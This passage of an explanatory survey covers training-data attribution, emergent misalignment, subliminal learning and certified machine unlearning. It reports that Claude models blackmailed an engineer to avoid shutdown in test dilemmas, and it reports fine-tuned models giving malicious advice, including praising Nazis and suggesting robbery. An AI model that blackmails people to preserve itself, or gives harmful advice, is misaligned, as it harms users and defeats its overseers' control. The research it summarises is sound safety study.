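An engineer often wants to explain a tendency, such as giving malicious advice, and one sample answer is a poor stand-in for it. Kowal and colleagues give an example in which a model recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions led to training data about legal terms and tax relief. Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the gradient of the loss on the answer with the gradient of an activation along a chosen direction v, such as one that represents "evil":

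(gradient of v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ,

where a stands for the activations in one layer. The ranking then depends on how a training example affects this direction, and less on the particular words in the answer.

To test the method, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples of bad advice, faulty code or similar faults. The misbehaviour can spread to other subjects, as it did in OpenAI's model trained on inaccurate health information. Deleting the most influential examples and retraining substantially reduced the misbehaviour, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top-ranked examples increased the misbehaviour. With insecure code, training on the full mixture produced an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples produced a score about ten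 times higher.

A much faster method measures how far each example's activations point along v. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to school maths problems, which don't resemble evil advice. On a real collection of conversations, it did better than the other methods. Training on the 5% it ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on everything, and reduced the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8.

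### Deleting or rewriting

In the tests of bad advice and faulty code, half of each mixture was harmful by design. Deleting examples from ordinary fine-tuning data has been less effective. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that seemed to encourage this most and the 2.5% that seemed to discourage it most. One of the encouraging examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with the answer that a fictional character has none.

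Luo and colleagues then retrained the models after changing these examples. Deleting them or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers had much larger effects. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were actual replies. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

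They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's scores on one set of harmful prompts. Higher scores are safer, and the model trained on unmodified data scored 0.792.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples that seemed to encourage refusal | Examples that seemed to discourage it | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
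| Counted twice | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that seemed to encourage refusal made no more difference than deleting those that seemed to discourage it. Rewriting examples as refusals helped only when influence functions had chosen them. Rewriting examples to comply did about as much damage with random examples as with those that seemed to encourage refusal most, although on another test, HarmBench, the chosen examples did considerably more damage (0.416, compared with 0.631 for random ones). The safer models also scored worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, falling from 0.516 to as low as 0.252.

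Rewriting answers teaches the model something new, which can work even if the original answers didn't cause the behaviour. Deletion probably did so little because either the remaining 97.5% of the data contained plenty of similar examples or the models had already learned the behaviour in pretraining. If they learned it in pretraining, no list of fine-tuning examples could contain the cause.

### Matching text and causes

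A simpler way to link an output to training data is to search for the same words. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo language models, shows users passages of the training data that match parts of an answer word for word. A match establishes that the text was in the data, which helps in checking a quotation or finding a likely source, but not that the model would have answered differently without that passage. The model may have learned the phrase from many other copies, or composed it from common words. The search can also miss text that influenced the answer, such as the sentence about the boy's knee, which can affect how a model uses "himself" without containing the word.

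Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also distinguish causal influence from overlap in wording, but their results show that overlap can be a strong clue to influence. They trained small models on Wikipedia or on old books, generated sentences with them, and searched for the training passages that had influenced each sentence. To score a search method, they trained the model for one more step on the passages the method found and measured the relative change in the sentence's probability. Training on one Wikipedia passage chosen by BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words, changed the probability by an average of 159%, compared with 134% for a passage chosen by their own method and 1.6% for a random passage.

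For sentences in the style of the old books, the order was reversed. With 20 passages, their method produced a change of 471% and BM25 a change of 104%, perhaps because many passages contribute to a style but few share a sentence's exact words. This score measures the effect of training on a passage once more, not the effect of never having trained on it. They also retrained without the selected passages. The loss on the sentences rose most when their method had chosen the passages, but they checked only four sentences.

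The choice of method therefore matters. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or shared words. For each pair of methods, the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples the other would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. For the other pairs, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

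When methods disagree like this, someone who wants to blame or clear a data source may be able to find one that supports their claim. The disagreement doesn't show which method is right, and different methods may detect different kinds of influence.

### Using a ranked list

An engineer debugging a wrong output can sensibly start with the top of a ranked list of training examples. If a page there contains the same wrong date that the model gave, it is worth correcting whether or not it caused the error. Its rank alone is not enough to show that it caused the error. To support that claim, the engineer would have to retrain without the page, retrain again without a random selection of training data of the same size, and repeat both with several seeds. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning run, but rarely for pretraining.

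If the error remains after the deletion, the page may still have contributed to it. The engineer could then search for copies and paraphrases and delete them together, since their joint effect may be many times the sum of their separate effects. For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a document played no part, and the scores can't be read as percentages of blame. If the error disappears, the page made a difference, but other examples that the engineer left in might have made a difference too, as B and C both did for the error on A.

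## Why does training on one task change behaviour on others?

An engineer who fixes a model's mistake about a date by retraining it on a page with the right date also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks. The effect on those tasks is usually too small to notice, but training on a narrow set of examples can sometimes change a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in those examples. How far a change spreads depends on how the gradients of different examples overlap, and people often can't predict that overlap from what the examples are about.

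### When training on one example helps or harms another

A gradient step on example i changes the weights by −ηgᵢ, where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss. The loss on another example j then changes by about

−η (gⱼ · gᵢ).

The step also lowers the loss on j if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their inner product positive, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. Kowal and colleagues get the same inner product by leaving the curvature out of an influence function, a common shortcut with mixed results.

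We can reuse the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starting with both weights at 0 and using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Example P has inputs (1, 1) and target 1, so its gradient is (−1, −1), and one step on it moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1). The table shows how that step affects the model on three other examples.

| Example | Inputs | Target | Gradient | Inner product with P's gradient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
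|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.095 |
| R | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 | +0.1 | +0.105 |
| S | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step on P helps Q, harms R and doesn't affect S. The weights (−1, 2) fit both P and R exactly, so the two don't contradict each other. The step harms R only because of the weights' current values.

In one layer of a network, the gradient for a single token is the product of the activations a that enter the layer and an error signal δ that comes back from the output. The inner product for two examples is therefore

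(aᵢ · aⱼ)(δᵢ · δⱼ).

Two examples affect each other through that layer only if both their activations and their error signals overlap. Superposition makes even unrelated features' activations overlap. Neighbouring features in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so training on one can change the outputs for the other.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new. Suppose a model has learned R perfectly, with weights (−1, 0), and a developer now trains it on P alone. Every step raises both weights by the same amount, until they reach (0, 1). The model's prediction for P is then correct, but its prediction for R has gone from −1 to 0. The weights (−1, 2) would have fit both, but P's loss is equally low at (0, 1). Alternating between P and R leads to (−1, 2), which is why developers often mix old examples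 into new training.

Checking for overlap before training would have missed this. The model initially fits R exactly, so R's gradient is zero and the formula predicts no harm. After one step, the weights are (−0.8, 0.2), R's gradient is (0.2, 0) and P's is (−1.6, −1.6). The inner product of the two gradients is now −0.32, and every further step on P worsens the model's fit to R.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

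In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. None of the requests was for flawed code, and the answers included no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice among the malicious answers.

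They also trained models on two control datasets, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of secure code and one of insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the model's behaviour depended on what the surrounding text implied about why the assistant had written the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. In mixtures of good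 and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, became misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

### Forgetting or a change of character?

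Forgetting is one possible explanation, but several results count against it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that fine-tuning may overwrite earlier safety training, so that the model partly returns to habits from pretraining. But OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version. Training on correct advice should also have caused some forgetting, but it didn't cause misalignment. On two large sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the misaligned models' scores correlated only weakly with the pretrained model's, at about 0.3.

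*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. When the model is later trained on bad advice about cars, strengthening a villainous character lowers the loss, but it also makes bad advice on other subjects more likely. The gradients for the car examples overlap with those for harmful answers elsewhere because the model produces both partly through the same features.

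The best evidence for this comes from blocking the shared part. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to the original model's activations produced misalignment without any fine-tuning.

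Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features in a million web documents from a pretraining collection (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). The documents most closely linked to the features were often stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but nobody has shown that pretraining a model without those stories would prevent emergent misalignment.

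Zhang and colleagues studied overlap more directly, without isolating a villainous character. They found that when a training prompt and a test prompt had similar activations before fine-tuning, fine-tuning tended to shift those activations in similar directions. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned to give bad financial advice without becoming more broadly misaligned.

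### What a stated purpose changes

Tan and colleagues turned the educational control into a method called inoculation prompting. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and left it out when testing the model. This greatly reduced broad misalignment on three datasets. A placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of errors in the code, did not help.

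They think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The loss function supports part of this. If the model gives the next token in the training data a probability p, the error signal for that token's score has size 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the signal from 0.9 to 0.4. But smaller errors can't be the whole explanation, because the inoculated models still learned to write insecure code.

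A simpler experiment shows that the method can suppress one learned habit without suppressing another. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

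Dubiński and colleagues found that a stated purpose can hide misalignment without preventing it. They retested the educational dataset with GPT-4.1, and the model gave misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training prompts. The original control had appeared aligned because its test questions lacked these cues.

Diluting bad data had a similar result, with misalignment appearing mainly when prompts resembled that data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and the resulting GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a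 poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model always answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

These results make later repairs harder to judge. In OpenAI's experiments, training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% on the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. Those models could also pass the usual tests, but they still misbehaved when the prompt resembled a coding task. Repair with secure code might work better on such prompts, but a low score on ordinary questions doesn't show that it does.

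### A liking for cats in lists of numbers

In emergent misalignment, a reader can see that the training answers are bad or odd. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the set-up. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained on these numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes acquires the teacher's liking for cats.

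Cloud and colleagues found that this happens mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. An example with two weights shows why. Suppose both models' weights start at (0, 0), and the trait is an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). One step of training on the trait moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.1). The teacher then labels an unrelated input, (1, 0), with its new output, 0.1.

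| Student's starting weights | Weights after learning that (1, 0) gives 0.1 | Output for (1, 1) before | Output for (1, 1) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as the teacher | (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −1) | 0 | −0.9 |

The first student's output moved halfway to the teacher's output of 0.2 for an input that was never in its training data. The second student learned from the same label but moved away from the trait.

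For small changes, the same argument works in any network. Let d be the teacher's change from the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. On the unrelated inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, and the inner product of this step with d is

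η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs, the student's step has no component away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless the two give identical outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it doesn't show that the trait will become noticeable.

The size of the effect seems to vary a good deal. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service,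 which also makes the explanation harder to check for the GPT models.

Subliminal learning could also complicate the evidence on emergent misalignment. Language models wrote most of the bad answers in those experiments, and the answers might carry traits of the model that wrote them, apart from their content. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by using chemistry answers that people had posted online. Training on the most downvoted answers still caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers also caused some, though less, so bad content was only part of the cause in that experiment. OpenAI's researchers also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries far less information about another model than a written answer does.

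### OpenAI's goblins

Training effects also spread unintentionally in commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to use goblins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. Use of these words grew with later models until staff investigated it in earnest.

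ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets investigators audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse, because developers reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

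OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress the creatures in Codex, its coding product. The evidence for the cause is good but circumstantial, since the account doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the reward. An engineer who searched only the data for ordinary conversations could have missed the reward, because it belonged to an optional feature that few people used.

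### Training that spreads too little

Developers often want training to change behaviour in situations outside the training data, but it may not. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%.

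Misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of them matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

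Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude 4's safety training did not carry over to the test. The training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while in the test the model had to act on its own with software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training made the model improve faster on the test, even though the tools were of no use for the training tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the prompt called it by a different name.

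These methods did not solve the problem in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The effects of training can spread too much or too little because the spread depends on what the examples have in common inside the model. Bad car advice and bad medical advice may share a villainous character, while a polite refusal in a chat may share little with a decision about whether to send a blackmail email. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and nobody can yet reliably calculate in advance how far the effects will spread.

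### Testing a fix far from the fault

Sorting training data by topic therefore doesn't show an engineer what the data will affect. A filter for harmful text would let through the number sequences and the odd musical tastes, and a review of safety data would not have included the reward for nerdy metaphors. After changing the data to fix a fault, the engineer has to test behaviour on subjects far from the one they changed.

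Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a set of such tests, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They leave out any item in the same field as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they measure

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no change, so the bad answers were responsible for most of the effect.

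The average shift varied widely among eight open models, with no clear relation to size. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect a general loss of ability, and Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited what LoRA could change. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

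Narrow tests missed some of the changes. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Models with identical rates on those questions often differed in how they misbehaved, especially in how much they deceived.

Asking more questions doesn't help if none of them contains the right cue, such as the fishing trip. Looking inside the model may help. OpenAI's researchers found that when 5% of the training data was bad, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their test questions. They knew which feature to watch because they had already compared misaligned models with normal ones. An engineer looking for a fault that nobody has seen before would not have such a comparison to work from.

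## What would count as removing training data from a model?

A model keeps what it learned from a file of training data even after the developer deletes the file. To judge whether the data has been removed from the model too, we need a standard for what the model should be like afterwards. The usual standard is a model trained without the data, although such a model may still contain much of the same information.

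### From deleting records to deleting their effects

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. They wanted systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted by Triantafillou and colleagues). According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), the learning algorithm in their method uses a small number of sums computed from the training data instead of the data itself. Deleting a record then means updating the sums, as with the five sums that describe the three data points. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that this works when the computations on the data are fixed in advance. In gradient descent they aren't, because each step depends on the results of the earlier ones.

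*SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), explains that much of the early research on unlearning responded to the right to erasure in EU law. This right lets people have their personal data deleted if, for example, they withdraw consent.

### The (ε, δ) definition

Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training algorithm. Retraining on the retain set gives the model A(D \ S). An unlearning algorithm U starts from the original model and produces an unlearned one. U meets the (ε, δ) definition if, for every set R of possible weights,

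Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ, and

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ.

R might be the set of all weights that make a model give a particular answer. The factor e^ε limits how much more likely that answer can be from one kind of model than from the other, and δ allows a small extra difference. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

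Of models trained without the photograph of a cat labelled "truck", 2% still call it a truck. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the share of unlearned models that call it a truck must be between 0.7% and 5.4%. A method that made every model reject the label would fail, because a few retrained models would accept it.

The definition compares distributions because retraining gives a different model with each random seed. A small distance between two sets of weights is also a poor test, as Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, and each training example affects only its own weight. If an unlearning method reduces one of these weights to 0.001, the result is very close to the retrained model, where that weight is 0, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the example was in the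 training data.

The definition is based on differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the distribution of models. A model trained this way already meets the definition for one record without any unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as deletion, because the record may still have a small influence. The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger forget sets. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard bound for k records is kε, so if ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 10 for a hundred. A bound of 10 rules out almost nothing, because it lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

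For most approximate methods, nobody knows ε and δ, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so researchers have to judge them by experiment.

### Circles and a star

Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a model that classifies a collection of shapes perfectly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because the retain set contains several others, but it no longer recognises the star, because few other stars remain. An unlearning method that reproduced the retrained model would have removed the data perfectly, even though the model could still recognise circles.

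They call this aim untraining. For capability removal, the model to match is one trained without *any* circles or stars, which would recognise neither. If S_full contains every training example of the unwanted kind, that model is A(D \ S_full) instead of A(D \ S). The developer usually has only a sample of S_full, so the method has to generalise from the sample to the rest.

Refitting the three-point model after deleting one of ten copies of C is also exact untraining, and it hardly changes the weights.

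Privacy requests usually call for untraining, while safety requests usually call for capability removal. A method that does one well may do the other badly. For example, Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues, who found that methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

Tests can mislead in the same way. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is some evidence of untraining, but the model may still have learned the subject from other examples. Low accuracy on the forget set isn't a good test of untraining either, because a model retrained without the forget set would still get the two circles right.

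Capability removal also requires specifying which examples belong in S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues leave out general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because a model can learn them from many different examples. Even for a narrow trait, the set can be hard to identify. For example, someone looking for the data that gave a model a liking for cats would not have included lists of numbers, even if the model had learned the trait from them.

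### A dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, while Triantafillou and colleagues would use "unlearning" for almost everything else.

| Aim | Term in Triantafillou and colleagues | Term in Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match a model trained without the chosen examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
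| Remove a subject or behaviour beyond those examples | Unlearning | Suppression, editing, alignment or obfuscation, depending on the intention |

They agree on the standard for deleting data but differ over whether removing a capability also has an objective standard. Yoon and colleagues argue that the standard for removing a capability depends on policy. A model that must forget how to make bombs could lose only step-by-step instructions, or much of chemistry as well. A request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the films.

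Defining S_full still requires these decisions, such as whether a chemistry textbook counts as an example of bomb-making. Once they are made, the definition provides a clear test for capability removal. A model that encodes the instructions but refuses to give them would fail the test, because a model trained without the instructions would not encode them.

Deleting a specified dataset can also mean removing a capability. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another model's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the newly trained model gets better at mathematics in general. Teaching it to refuse the original questions would leave this improvement in place. Successful unlearning has to remove the improvement if a model retrained without the data would lack it, but should leave the skill alone if the retrained model would have learned it from other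 data.

One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading language model to provide a comparison. Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost doesn't change what a claim of deletion means. They suggest using the best available substitute, such as a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the data, and stating what it fails to capture. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers qualified it, as in "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning", and tied each term to a specific guarantee. That seems enough to prevent most of the confusion, because readers would know which model the result should match.

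### Exact unlearning with shards and slices

Retraining is exact but slow, so Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to retrain only part of a system. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". Training and prediction work as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging gradients between them.
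3. Divide each shard into slices. Train its model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a checkpoint of the weights before adding each slice.
4. To make a prediction, run all the models and take a majority vote.

To delete an example, the developer finds the model trained on it, returns to the checkpoint saved before the slice containing the example was added, and retrains from there without the example. The deletion is exact because the example never affected that checkpoint or the other models. The rule for combining the models' votes must not depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues tried training another model to weight the votes, but the small gain in accuracy did not justify having to retrain that model as well.

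With S shards, one deletion means retraining 1/S of the system. If K requests arrive together and fall on shards at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

The figures in the table are for 20 shards and don't include the savings from slices. Those in the last column are for a developer who handles each request as it arrives.

| Requests | Shards affected if handled together | Total cost if handled one at a time |
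|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 full retrainings |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |

Sharding therefore saves little retraining once there are about three times as many requests as shards. A single person whose details appear in 20 randomly placed documents counts as 20 requests. Bourtoule and colleagues expect requests to be rare, citing an estimate of about one per million data points. They also suggest putting people who are likely to request deletion into a few small shards, but warn that this could make predictions less fair if those people belong to particular groups.

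Slicing saves less retraining than sharding. Each stage of training includes all the earlier slices, so the last stage is the longest, and any deletion means repeating it. With R slices, one deletion requires on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the work of fully retraining the shard's model. Even with very many slices, retraining is only about 1.5 times as fast as with none.

Sharding can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from less data. When Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, predicting purchases and reading house numbers. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on the purchase task and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on the house-number task.

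On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of images, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of images with the right label among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, so each of the 20 models trains on only about 64 per class. The house-number data has about 60,000 per class, which leaves each model with about 3,000.

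Sharding lowers accuracy less when every model starts from the same pretrained network. Bourtoule and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet, split a smaller set of images into ten shards, and adapted a copy of the network to each shard. Accuracy was only about four points lower than without sharding. But only the data used for the adaptation is easy to delete this way. Deleting an ImageNet picture would mean retraining the shared network and then all ten models.

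### Certified removal for convex models

Certified removal changes the weights directly and comes with a proof that the result meets the (ε, δ) definition. Guo and colleagues developed it for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. It has three parts:

1. During training, add a random term b·w to the loss, where w is the weights and b is a vector of random noise.
2. To delete an example, take a Newton step, the correction that leaves the deleted example's curvature out of H.
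3. Add a bound on the remaining error to a running total, and retrain from scratch when the total exceeds a set budget.

For least squares, the Newton step is exact and the noise is unnecessary. For logistic regression, the curvature changes with the weights, so the step slightly misses the minimum of the loss on the retain set. The gradient u of that loss is then small but not zero, and it can reveal something about the deleted example.

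The noise hides this. The weights after the step exactly minimize the loss with noise b − u instead of b. If the noise varies widely compared with u, then b and b − u are almost equally likely, so retraining would have produced the same weights with almost the same probability. The ratio of the two probabilities gives ε.

Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. Deleting an image took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training, and oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections to the model. They also trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

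This proof doesn't apply to deep networks. It requires a loss with a single lowest point, so that each value of b leads to one retrained model and the bound limits how far the Newton step can land from that model. A deep network retrained without an example may settle at a different low point, far from the current weights, and the curvature at the current weights gives no information about that point.

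Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying removal only from a network's last, linear layer. The earlier layers must then be trained either on public data that nobody will ask to delete or with differential privacy. On images of house numbers, at a strict setting of ε ≈ 0.1, the version whose earlier layers were trained with differential privacy was 71.2% accurate, against 22.7% for a network trained entirely that way.

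A certificate for whole networks now exists. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, prove one that makes no assumption about the loss. They shrink the weights, if necessary, so that the whole weight vector has length at most C₀. They then fine-tune on the retain set for T steps, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding random noise to every weight at every step. The limits bound how far apart two models can be if one learned from the forget set and the other did not, and the noise hides the difference. With learning rate γ, the variance of the noise at each step is

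σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

Over all T steps, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of σ√T, which is at least 3C₀√log(1/δ) / ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this lower bound is about ten times C₀, the maximum length of the entire weight vector. This simple formula shows why accuracy tends to suffer, although fine-tuning repairs some of the damage. In practice, Koloskova and colleagues use a more refined formula, and they report better results than earlier methods.

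*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, a 2026 follow-up, reduces the loss of accuracy by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. A broader survey of unlearning, *SoK* (2026), still describes non-convexity as a key barrier to certifying unlearning in large models.

The certificate for whole networks also shows only that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy fine-tuning, rather than from an ordinary retrained model. A method that set every weight to zero would pass this test perfectly, so passing it does not show that the model is still useful.

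### Why weights cannot prove deletion

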